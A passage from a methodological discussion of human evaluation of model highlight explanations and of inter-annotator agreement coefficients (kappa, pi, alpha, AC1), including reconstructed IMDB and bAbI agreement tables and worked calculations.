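Researchers also decide which label, if any, to show annotators. Mohankumar and colleagues showed them the model's predictions. Forward simulation has to hide the predictions, and in free marking the annotator supplies a label. If a study shows the true label beside a model's highlights and the model was wrong, annotators judge the words as reasons for a label the model did not output.

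Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the model's mistakes. Mihaila evaluated explanations only where the classifier was right, arguing that this captures genuine decision-making and not patterns of error. This choice can change a result substantially. If Vashishth and colleagues had counted only correct predictions, acceptance of the original IMDB highlights would have risen from 84 to 87 per cent, and acceptance for bAbI with permuted weights, where most predictions were wrong, from 22 to 40 per cent. Leaving out mistakes also means that a study can't show how people judge explanations of wrong predictions, which are the ones people most want explained.

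The wording of the question also matters. Words are relevant if they have some bearing on the label, but sufficient only if a reader could reach the label from them alone. The five words from the *Pallbearer* review are mostly relevant, but they were not sufficient for the guesser. Mohankumar and colleagues separated two related ideas, completeness and correctness. On SNLI, the Diversity LSTM did better on completeness (67.7 per cent) than on correctness (61.1), the reverse of the order on Yelp, so neither criterion is consistently harder.

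Treviso and Martins intended the "unsure" box partly as a measure of sufficiency. On IMDB, people matched the classifier 89.25 per cent of the time, whether attention or erasure had picked the words. But they ticked "unsure" for 23 per cent of the texts with attention words and 5 per cent of those with erasure words. The two methods' words overlapped by 85 per cent on average, so the choice of words can hardly explain such a difference. Without a definition of how unsure an annotator must be to tick the box, a tick may depend on the annotator's mood as much as on the display.

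### Language models as annotators

Since language models are cheaper than people, researchers also use them as judges. Mihaila's preparatory tests come closest to the task of highlighting words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's marks matched human ones with an F1 of 0.69 on SST-2 and 0.81 on CoLA, while GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, scored 0.60 and 0.37. These figures may be slightly too high because Mihaila tried seven prompts and kept the best. However, both models are long out of date, and newer ones may well do better.

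Several recent studies test language models as judges of written explanations, a related but different task:

- *Beyond Naïve Prompting* concerns explanations of how context should change a forecast. Three language models agreed with the human majority (2025) on 60 items, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.84.
- In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, the judges scored explanations of small parts of a neural network (2026). Kappa with people was 0.86 for task accuracy and 0.75 for the description, but 0.48 for the soundness of the plan to validate the explanation.
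- *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* reports kappas of 0.39 and 0.37 (2026) between a language model and each of two people, who reached 0.43 with each other on the same 104 explanations.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the studies compared the models with different human answers. The kappas of 0.39 and 0.37 came from comparisons with one person's answers. The forecasting study used a majority vote, which removes much of the disagreement among individuals and is easier to match. For the explanations of neural networks, the researchers took the lower of two people's scores. The models also did worst where people agreed least, as on the validation plans, where the researchers advise against relying on the models' scores. A kappa between a model and a person is hard to interpret without the kappa between two people on the same items, and none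 of these figures can replace a test on highlighted words.

Anchoring affects language models too. Palta and colleagues also gave their questions to 17 models. When an argument against the correct answer was present, the average rating from OpenAI's models fell by about 1.7 points, more than the human average did. Arguments for correct answers raised the models' ratings but lowered people's, so replacing the human raters with models would have reversed that result.

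## How is agreement beyond chance computed?

When two annotators answer yes or no to the same samples, each sample falls into one of four groups: both accepted it, both rejected it, only one accepted it, or only the other did. Cohen's kappa needs nothing but the sizes of these groups. Vashishth and colleagues did not publish the sizes, but their percentages and kappas together are enough to work them out. For the 200 IMDB reviews, with A and B as names for the two annotators, the counts come to:

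| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| A: not relevant | 8 | 96 | 104 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

These counts are reconstructed, not published. The reconstruction assumes that each sample received two answers and that the published kappa was calculated over all 200 samples together.

### From four counts to kappa

The observed agreement is the share of samples on which A and B gave the same answer:

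p_o = (88 + 96) / 200 = 0.92

Some of this agreement would have occurred even if the answers had been unrelated. A accepted 96 of the 200 reviews, or 48 per cent, and so did B. If B's answers had nothing to do with A's, B would have accepted 48 per cent of the reviews that A accepted, the same share as of all the others. Both would then have accepted 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.2304 of the reviews and rejected 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.2704 of them. The expected agreement is the sum:

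p_e = 0.2304 + 0.2704 = 0.5008

If a is the share of samples that A accepts and b the share that B accepts, the general formula for yes-or-no answers is:

p_e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

With more than two possible answers, there is one product for each answer. Kappa then divides the agreement above the expected level by the most that was possible above that level:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.4192 / 0.4992 = 0.84

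For whole reviews, the annotators would have matched by chance on about 100 of the 200. They matched on 184, which is 84 of the 100 possible matches beyond chance.

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) explains that Cohen's correction for chance takes each annotator's totals as observed and assumes that the two sets of answers are statistically independent. Two annotators who each accepted 90 per cent of the samples, without regard to each other or to the text, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them, whereas two annotators who tossed coins would agree on half. The IMDB figure is close to a half because half the reviews had permuted weights, and the annotators rejected most of those.

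The kappa formula compares the real annotators with an imaginary pair who have the same habits but pay no attention to the samples. This doesn't imply that the real annotators guess, and kappa can't identify which of the 184 matching answers, if any, matched by luck.

A kappa of 1 means the two annotators agreed on everything. A kappa of 0 means they agreed exactly as often as the imaginary pair would, which can be very often if both say yes to nearly everything. Negative values mean they agreed less often than that, either by accident in a small sample or because they read the question in opposite ways. The lowest possible value is −p_e / (1 − p_e), reached when p_o is 0, so it isn't always −1 (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). For example, if A accepts 80 per cent of the samples and B accepts only the other 20 per cent, they never agree,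 but p_e is 0.32 and kappa is −0.47. If both annotators accept every sample, p_e is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

### Recovering the two tables

Given the average acceptance rates of 84 and 12 per cent for the two sets of 100 IMDB reviews, two annotators must have given 2 × (84 + 12) = 192 "relevant" answers out of 400. A review that both accepted accounts for two of these answers, and a review on which they differed accounts for one:

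2 × (reviews both accepted) + disagreements = 192

So the number of disagreements must be even, and each candidate number fixes how many reviews both accepted and how many both rejected. The bAbI averages were 98.5 and 22, which gives 241 "relevant" answers and an odd number of disagreements. Trying the possibilities in turn gives one match for each dataset:

| Dataset | Disagreements | Both accepted | Both rejected | p_o | Kappa |
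|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 14 | 89 | 97 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | 16 | 88 | 96 | 0.92 | **0.84** |
| IMDB | 18 | 87 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| bAbI | 15 | 113 | 72 | 0.925 | 0.84 |
| bAbI | 17 | 112 | 71 | 0.915 | **0.82** |
| bAbI | 19 | 111 | 70 | 0.905 | 0.80 |

The bold values are the published ones. Kappa falls as disagreements increase, so disagreement counts further from these give kappas further from the published values. For bAbI, both annotators accepted 112 samples and both rejected 71, while one alone accepted 8 and the other alone accepted 9. Expected agreement is (120 × 121 + 80 × 79) / 200² = 0.521, and kappa is 0.394 / 0.479 = 0.82.

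The published figures determine everything in these tables except the division into 8 and 8, or 8 and 9, which hardly affects kappa. If A had accepted the highlighted words in all 16 of the disputed IMDB reviews and B in none, kappa would be 0.841 instead of 0.840. So nobody can tell from kappa whether one annotator was more lenient than the other.

The figures support the assumption that each kappa covers all 200 samples. With original weights, the bAbI annotators gave only 3 "not relevant" answers out of 200. Since 3 is odd, at least one of them must belong to a disagreement, so kappa for those 100 samples alone could be at most 0.66. The published value can't come from the original IMDB reviews alone either, because the number of disagreements among them must be even, and four would give a kappa of about 0.85 and six about 0.78.

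Those 3 "not relevant" answers on original samples can account for at most 3 of the bAbI annotators' 17 disagreements, so at least 14 must concern samples with permuted weights. The annotators agreed on 97 or 99 of the 100 original samples but only 84 or 86 of the permuted ones. Evidently, they found it harder to decide whether shuffled highlights were relevant to the answer than to approve highlights that fitted it. The IMDB percentages leave too many possibilities open for a similar calculation.

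### How precise are the two kappas?

Another 200 reviews from the same sources would have given a somewhat different kappa. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. The simplest formula goes back to Cohen:

SE = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) )

Here n is the number of samples. For IMDB, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / (200 × 0.4992²)) = 0.038. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.92. For bAbI, the standard error is 0.041 and the interval is 0.74 to 0.90. The 0.02 difference between the datasets is much smaller than either margin of error, so it is no evidence that people found one task easier to judge. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving the width of these intervals would take about 800 samples for each task.

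Cohen later helped to correct the standard error formula. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) point out that the old formula comes from contradictory assumptions, because it fixes the annotators' totals but lets the individual cells vary as if the totals were free. The corrected version fixes only the number of samples. In their example with 200 cases and three categories, the old formula gives a standard error of 0.062 and the corrected one gives 0.054. They conclude from many numerical examples that the old formula tends to overstate the uncertainty, which makes its intervals too wide and its tests too cautious.

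For the two reconstructed tables, both formulas give the same intervals to two decimal places. The formulas match exactly when there are two possible answers and each annotator gives each answer half the time, and both pairs of annotators came fairly close to that. The corrected formula is safer when the totals are more lopsided, and standard statistical software can calculate it.

These intervals account for chance in which samples were drawn, but not in which annotators were chosen. A different pair might interpret "relevant" more strictly or disagree with each other more, and no formula can estimate that variation from one pair's answers.

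Researchers sometimes report instead that kappa differs significantly from zero. Artstein and Poesio cite Cohen's own remark that this is trivial, because one normally expects much more of a measurement than that it beats chance. It is more important to know how far the annotators may be from perfect agreement, which a confidence interval shows directly. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) also recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement scores, but Vashishth and colleagues gave none.

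### Other definitions of expected agreement

For yes-or-no answers from two people, the common alternatives to kappa can all be written as the same ratio as kappa, with the same observed agreement. They differ in p_e because they are based on different assumptions about what unrelated answers would look like.

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, which dates from 1954, ignores the annotators' habits and treats every category as equally likely. With k categories, p_e is 1/k. For yes-or-no answers that is a half, and the ratio simplifies to

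S = 2p_o − 1

S is the formula that uses coin tosses as its baseline. With two categories, it is identical to what some researchers call prevalence-adjusted kappa. It gives 0.84 for IMDB and 0.83 for bAbI. Researchers can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses, a weakness that Artstein and Poesio trace back to Scott in 1955. If the IMDB annotators had also had an "unsure" option and never chosen it, p_e would fall to a third and S would rise to 0.88, with every answer unchanged.

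Scott's pi uses the observed answers, but pools them. If q is the share of "yes" among all the answers from both annotators, then

p_e = q² + (1 − q)²

Scott's pi calculates chance agreement by assuming that both annotators choose each label at the same rate, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates. For IMDB, the shared rate q is 192/400 = 0.48. The two annotators' reconstructed totals are equal, so pi and kappa are equal too.

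Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more annotators. Because annotators can then partly agree on a sample, Fleiss counted the pairs of answers that match. If two annotators accept a highlight and a third rejects it, one of the three pairs matches, and the sample scores 1/3. Observed agreement, p_o, is the average score over all samples. Expected agreement is computed as for pi, from the pooled answers of all annotators. Artstein and Poesio explain that the name is misleading, because the measure does not generalise Cohen's kappa. Davies and Fleiss later extended Cohen's kappa itself, but papers that report a "kappa" for several annotators often mean Fleiss' kappa.

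Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. When categories have no order, so that any two different answers count as fully different, D_o is simply 1 − p_o. D_e is the probability that two answers drawn from the pool will differ. Unlike Scott's formula, alpha doesn't allow the same answer to be drawn twice, which is a small correction for limited data. For IMDB the pool holds 192 "yes" and 208 "no" answers:

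D_e = 2 × 192 × 208 / (400 × 399) = 0.5005

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.5005 = 0.840.

Gwet's AC1 is the most recent of the group. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008), it appears as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa, which can be unexpectedly low when annotators agree on nearly everything. For yes-or-no answers,

p_e = 2q(1 − q)

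For yes/no judgements, AC1's expected agreement is 1 minus that of Scott's pi. When yes and no are equally common, both are a half. As one answer comes to dominate, expected agreement rises towards 1 for pi and falls towards 0 for AC1, so the two coefficients can differ widely for the same data.

The choice of coefficient makes almost no difference on the film reviews and the bAbI exercises, but it would for an invented pair of annotators, one lenient and one strict. Suppose the lenient annotator accepts 160 of 200 highlights and the strict one accepts only 40 of those 160. They agree on the 40 that both accept and the 40 that both reject, so p_o is 0.40.

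| Coefficient | p_e for yes-or-no answers | IMDB | bAbI | Lenient and strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | −0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | q² + (1 − q)² | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as for pi, without drawing an answer twice | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2q(1 − q) | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.20 |

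### Is alpha the same as Cohen's kappa?

Cohen's kappa and alpha can differ even with two annotators, unordered categories and no missing answers. The lenient and strict pair meet all three conditions, and their kappa is 0.12 while their alpha is −0.20. Some guides treat the two measures as interchangeable in this case, and James writes that they are mathematically equivalent.

Artstein and Poesio derive the actual relationship, which is with Scott's pi. If N is the total number of answers, their result amounts to

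α = π + (1 − π) / N

The difference shrinks as N grows. With 400 answers and a pi of 0.84, it is only 0.0004. The difference between kappa and pi comes instead from the annotators' different acceptance rates. With two annotators and yes-or-no answers, expected agreement is higher for pi than for kappa by (a − b)² / 2, where a and b are the two acceptance rates. For the invented pair, that is 0.6² / 2 = 0.18, which raises expected agreement from 0.32 to 0.50, and more data would not reduce this gap.

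The confusion is understandable because people who agree often must also accept similar numbers of samples, so all three coefficients nearly coincide. Even if all 16 IMDB disagreements had gone the same way, kappa would have been only 0.001 higher than pi. Artstein and Poesio also show that the difference tends to shrink as the number of annotators grows. In a study with 18 annotators, they found that alpha and a version based on individual totals never differed beyond the third decimal place.

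### Which coefficient fits which study?

The formulas can't settle whether the difference in leniency between the lenient and strict annotators should count against them. Cohen's kappa takes their totals as given. With 160 and 40 acceptances, the highest agreement they could have reached is 0.40, which is above the 0.32 expected from unrelated answers. Scott's pi and alpha compare the same 0.40 with 0.50, the agreement expected from two people who both accept at the pair's pooled rate, so the pair's agreement is below the level expected by chance.

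Artstein and Poesio argue for pi or alpha for measuring reliability. Researchers who repeat a study will use different annotators, so individual differences that affect the answers, including leniency, make the results harder to reproduce. They see a different use for kappa, which they illustrate with two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The two will often disagree, but when both recommend buying a stock, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Likewise, a highlight accepted by both a lenient and a strict annotator deserves more trust than one accepted by two lenient annotators.

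Artstein and Poesio point out that pi can be calculated whatever the annotators' totals are. They call it a misconception that pi assumes equal totals, which other researchers they discuss give as a reason to use kappa whenever totals differ. In their view, the choice should depend on whether the study is about these two annotators or about annotators in general. That seems right, and it would favour pi or alpha for most studies of highlighted words, since hardly anyone wants to know only what two particular people thought. It's also a reason to use more than two annotators. Krippendorff recommends at least three, chosen by stated criteria and working independently from written instructions.

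The way samples are divided among annotators often narrows the choice further. Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every sample. If Vashishth and colleagues had shared the work among a larger group, with two answers per sample, the formula could not be used because there would be no individual totals for A and B. Fleiss' kappa would still work, because it requires only the same number of answers for each sample, whoever gave them. With two answers per sample it equals Scott's pi, so the result for IMDB would again be 0.84.

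Alpha is the natural choice when some answers are missing, for instance because annotators may skip samples they can't decide on. If one of three annotators skips a sample, the other two answers still count. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) sets out the calculation, starting with two observers who give complete yes-or-no answers and building up to any number of observers, missing answers and other kinds of scale.

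Alpha can also give partial credit. If the options are "relevant", "partly relevant" and "not relevant", a "relevant" against a "partly relevant" is a milder disagreement than a "relevant" against a "not relevant", but Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa count both as full disagreements. Alpha lets researchers assign a distance to each pair of answers, and Cohen's weighted kappa does the same for two annotators. In an example by Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 remarks into three categories and disagree on 12. When 6 of the 12 count as half a disagreement, observed disagreement falls from 0.12 to 0.09, but kappa rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, because the same weighting also lowers the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers choose the distances, and different choices give different values for the same answers, so a weighted coefficient is hard to interpret unless the paper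 states the distances.

S and AC1 appeal mainly to researchers whose annotators give one answer most of the time. James notes that some recent studies of very uneven data report AC1 alongside kappa. Reporting both is better than choosing the higher one, because a gap between them comes from their different definitions of chance, not from additional agreement. The most useful thing to publish is the two-by-two table itself, because readers can use its four counts to calculate every coefficient described here for yes-or-no answers and to see which annotator was more lenient.

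## What does a kappa of 0.84 tell the reader?

Vashishth and colleagues called kappas of 0.84 and 0.82 near-perfect, relying on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, agreement is "slight" for a kappa up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" from 0.81.

The bands have no empirical basis. Landis and Koch did not check, for instance, whether studies with a kappa above 0.81 held up better than studies below it. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them to practitioners as a useful guideline.

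Other statisticians drew the lines elsewhere. In 1981, Fleiss called values below 0.40 "poor", those from there up to 0.75 "fair to good" and those above 0.75 "excellent". Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out McHugh's stricter version of the Landis and Koch scale, which calls values above 0.90 "almost perfect", those from 0.80 to 0.90 "strong" and those from 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate".

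According to that article, McHugh's reason is that nobody should call 61 per cent agreement "substantial" in a clinical laboratory, where a 40 per cent error rate would be serious. But when both answers are equally common, annotators with a kappa of 0.61 agree on about 80 per cent of the items, not 61 per cent. A stricter scale may still be a good idea for laboratories, but this argument doesn't show that it is.

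All four scales put 0.84 and 0.82 in a good band. But the approximate 95 per cent intervals run from 0.76 to 0.92 for IMDB and from 0.74 to 0.90 for bAbI. Both intervals extend below 0.81, and the scales' labels are weaker for the values at the lower ends.

| Scale | 0.84 (IMDB estimate) | 0.76 (IMDB, lower end) | 0.74 (bAbI, lower end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | almost perfect | substantial | substantial |
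| Fleiss | excellent | excellent | fair to good |
| McHugh | strong | moderate | moderate |
| Krippendorff, for alpha | reliable | tentative conclusions only | tentative conclusions only |

Because there are so many scales for interpreting agreement, researchers can usually find one that describes their result favourably. One safeguard is to fix the cut-off before collecting the answers. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), the researchers set floors of 0.80 and 0.667 for Krippendorff's alpha before experts judged whether answers stated particular claims. The experts reached 0.53 on one version of the question and 0.49 on another. Both values missed both floors, although they count as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

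James cites a more radical proposal from 2021 by Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. They would instead compare a study's agreement with the agreement found in replications. For the film reviews, a second team could give the same 200 samples to new annotators. If new pairs typically reached only 0.65, the original 0.84 would mostly reflect an unusually like-minded pair. But the second team would need the original instructions, which Vashishth and colleagues did not publish.

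### The same agreement, a lower kappa

A verbal scale isn't useful for interpreting a kappa of 0.84, because the same value can mean quite different things in different studies. Kappa depends on how often the annotators agree and on prevalence, which is how common each answer is. Suppose two annotators agree on 92 of 100 highlights, the same rate as on the IMDB reviews, and both accept the same number of highlights. Their kappa then depends on how many they accept.

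| Highlights each annotator accepts | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 70 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 95 | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.16 |

The annotators disagree on eight highlights in every row, yet the Landis and Koch label falls from "almost perfect" to "slight". Conversely, a kappa of 0.84 means eight disagreements in 100 when the two answers are equally common, but only one or two when annotators accept 95 per cent of the highlights.

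Feinstein and Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990. It looks less odd if you consider only the rejections, which are rare. In the bottom row, each annotator rejects five highlights and they disagree on eight, so they both reject only one of the same highlights. Their agreement on what to accept is very high mostly because they accept nearly every highlight.

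The same thing happened in *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases. Two annotators agreed on whether the text appealed to the bandwagon effect in 45 of 50 articles, but the agreement expected by chance was 0.87, so kappa was only 0.23. One annotator marked the effect in three articles and the other in four, and they disagreed on five, so they both marked it in only one. The 90 per cent agreement is accurate, but kappa is more informative for someone who wants to collect examples of the bandwagon effect.

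Kappa can fall to zero even when annotators agree on almost every item. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had two experts tag pairs of sentences with the kinds of reasoning needed to relate one sentence to the other. For a tag that covers classical logical patterns such as modus ponens, the experts agreed on 98.99 per cent of the pairs but had a kappa of nearly zero. Both had used the tag very rarely. If each had used it once in 198 pairs, but on different pairs, they would have agreed on 98.99 per cent with a kappa of −0.005. Two pairs would be too few to show that they disagreed about logical patterns in general.

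If one annotator gives every item the same answer and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly zero, because observed and expected agreement are equal. If all the answers are the same, kappa is undefined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) had this problem with a group of papers chosen because they all focused on race, so it reports percentage agreement and AC1 for that group instead.

Many researchers now report a second coefficient beside a low kappa, usually Gwet's AC1 or the prevalence-adjusted kappa, 2p_o − 1. The second coefficient can be much higher. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6 per cent of their labels, most of which were "correct". Kappa was 0.067 and prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.853. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in reviews of published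 papers were correct, and agreed on 85.8 per cent of them. Kappa was 0.28 and AC1 was 0.82.

In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts labelled the same ten citations from one dataset as on point or not. All three agreed on eight of the ten, which gave an AC1 of 0.85 and a kappa of −0.07. Those figures are possible only if 28 of the 30 answers were the same and one analyst dissented on each of two citations. No citation had a majority for the rarer answer, so this sample can't show, whichever coefficient is used, whether the analysts would agree on citations where that answer is correct.

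### Real and shuffled highlights apart

Across all 200 IMDB reviews, the two answers were about equally common, so kappa was close to its maximum for 92 per cent agreement when both annotators accept at the same rate. But the annotators accepted 84 per cent of the original highlights and 12 per cent of the permuted ones, so within each half of the data one answer was much more common than the other, which lowers kappa for a given level of agreement.

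The published percentages and the 16 disagreements reconstructed from them allow an estimate of kappa for each half, on the assumption that the disagreements fell evenly, eight in each. Observed agreement is then 0.92 in both. For the original highlights:

p_e = 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.731

κ = (0.92 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) = 0.70

For the permuted highlights, expected agreement is 0.789 and kappa is 0.62. The annotators agreed equally often in each half and in the full set, but kappa is much lower in each half than the 0.84 for the full set.

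If the disagreements fell unevenly, one of these kappas would be lower and the other higher, but their average, weighted by 1 − p_e, would still be about 0.67. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) derive a weighted average of the same form for tasks where annotators can give an item several labels.

The two annotators gave 3 "not relevant" answers in total on the original bAbI highlights, so they disagreed on either one exercise or three. If they disagreed on one, kappa is about 0.66 for the original highlights and 0.53 for the permuted ones. If they disagreed on three, it is about 0 and 0.59. All four values are below the pooled 0.82. The difference between 0.66 and 0 depends on whether there was one exercise that both annotators rejected, so it means little.

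We can estimate how much of the pooled kappa comes from mixing the two kinds of highlight by imagining two annotators who can tell original highlights from shuffled ones but otherwise ignore the text. Each accepts a random 84 per cent of the original IMDB highlights and a random 12 per cent of the shuffled ones. On average their kappa would be zero within each kind, but they would agree on 76 per cent of all 200 reviews, and their pooled kappa would be 0.52. So about 0.52 of the 0.84 reflects the contrast between original and shuffled highlights, and the other 0.32 reflects agreement about particular reviews within each kind. For bAbI, the imagined annotators' pooled kappa would be 0.61.

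A sceptical reader could conclude that the controls inflated the result. Most people will reject a highlight on "of", "film" and "then", so a study can get a lot of easy agreement by including enough highlights like these. Kappa also depends on the proportion of controls. If 180 of the reviews had original weights and only 20 had permuted ones, the same 92 per cent agreement in each group would give a pooled kappa of 0.78.

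But Vashishth and colleagues wanted to know whether people could tell the original weights from shuffled ones, and a kappa for the original highlights alone would leave out that contrast. The pooled 0.84 shows that two people judged the mixed set in nearly the same way, and the acceptance rates show that their judgements mostly separated original from shuffled highlights. The figure is misleading as evidence that people nearly always agree about which of a model's own highlights are justified. 0.70 is a better estimate of that agreement.

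Pooling two groups doesn't always raise kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, kappa for correctness was 0.12 on points by human reviewers, 0.47 on points by AI reviewers and 0.28 on all points together. Judging from the figures, one answer was far more common than the other in both groups, so pooling them did not balance the answers as it did for IMDB.

### Do the alternatives help or hide?

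AC1 and 2p_o − 1 give a very different impression of the same halves. All the figures for separate halves come from the reconstruction. Where bAbI has two values, the first is for one disagreement among the original highlights and the second is for three.

| Samples | Disagreements | Kappa | 2p_o − 1 | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 8 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| IMDB, permuted | 8 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
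| IMDB, all | 16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, original | 1 or 3 | 0.66 or −0.01 | 0.98 or 0.94 | 0.99 or 0.97 |
| bAbI, permuted | 16 or 14 | 0.53 or 0.59 | 0.68 or 0.72 | 0.76 or 0.79 |
| bAbI, all | 17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On IMDB, splitting the data lowers kappa, leaves 2p_o − 1 unchanged and raises AC1. A researcher who chose a coefficient after seeing this table could report a value as low as 0.62 or as high as 0.90 from the same answers.

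Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one answer dominates. Gwet holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the AC1 formula enforces this limit. AC1 also tends to stay closer than kappa to the percentage of agreement, so clinicians may find it easier to accept. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder agreed on at least 88 per cent of cases. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

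Another advantage of AC1 is its stability. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The bAbI figures fit this. Two more disagreements among the original highlights lower kappa from 0.66 to −0.01, but AC1 only from 0.99 to 0.97.

The main objection to AC1, which Menzner and Leidner take from Vach and Gerke (2023), is that it measures something different from kappa, so it isn't a more accurate version of it. Menzner and Leidner add that both AC1 and 2p_o − 1 can be positive when annotators answer independently, as long as they share a strong preference for one answer.

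Two people who each accepted a random 98.5 per cent of the original bAbI highlights, without reading anything, would agree on 97 per cent of them on average. Their AC1 would be 0.97 and their 2p_o − 1 would be 0.94, the same values as in the table for three disagreements. The real annotators were surely reading, since they rejected most of the shuffled highlights. But an AC1 of 0.97 on the original highlights is no evidence of that, just as a kappa near zero is no evidence that they disagreed.

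The case for 2p_o − 1 is weaker still, because this statistic is only the observed agreement on a different scale. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* presents its prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.853 as confirmation that disagreements were rare. That kappa is calculated from the 92.6 per cent observed agreement alone, so it can't confirm this.

Researchers also apply the old labels to the new coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this for AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa's. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well models locate events in videos, reports AC1 without kappa and still uses the Landis and Koch labels. On surgery videos, two annotators agreed on 83 per cent of quality checks, with an AC1 of 0.782, which would be "substantial". If the checks had only two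 possible answers, those two figures imply a Scott's pi between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on rounding, which is "slight" or "fair" on the same scale. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) calls prevalence-adjusted values of 0.97 to 1.00 almost perfect, but those values mean only that the annotators agreed on at least 98.5 per cent of the items.

Leaving out kappa can be reasonable when skewed answers are part of a study's design. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, the researchers expected most items in each validation set to get the same answer, and wanted to check that people gave it. Percentage agreement is useful for that purpose. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who inspect an aircraft with a checklist of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay empty, and two engineers who both check for a defect and leave its box empty have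 agreed on something important.

Studies of highlighted words are different because the rare answer is often the interesting one: researchers want to know whether people can spot a model's bad highlights. A direct way to report agreement is to give, for each answer, how often one annotator's choice matched the other's. On the original IMDB highlights, with eight disagreements split evenly between the annotators, each annotator accepted 84 and rejected 16. When one accepted a highlight, the other did too in 80 of 84 cases, or 95 per cent. For rejections, the match was 12 of 16, or 75 per cent. These two percentages are easier to interpret than any of the three coefficients, and they show which answer the annotators agreed on less often.

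Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main coefficient in advance, then report it with the observed agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative. Their advice would stop people from switching to AC1 only when kappa turns out low. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports kappa, 2p_o − 1 and AC1 side by side, which at least lets readers see how much the agreement score depends on the definition of chance.

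### How many samples are enough?

One hundred reviews are too few to measure kappa precisely within one half of the data. For the original IMDB highlights, the estimated kappa is 0.70, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.50 to 0.90. The difference between the two halves' kappas, 0.70 and 0.62, could therefore easily be due to chance.

Small samples are common. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people judged whether articles expressed uncertainty about economic policy, and each pair had 40 articles in common. One pair's kappa was 0.83, close to the IMDB figure, but its interval ran from 0.62 to 1.00. Another pair's was 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Combining all 120 comparisons gave 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85. The paper gives these intervals, but James reports that Klie and colleagues examined 591 language datasets in 2024 and found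 many papers that gave a kappa without considering sample size or the imbalance between answers.

Cohen's simple formula for the standard error can be rearranged to show how many samples a study needs:

n = 1.96² × p_o(1 − p_o) / (w² × (1 − p_e)²)

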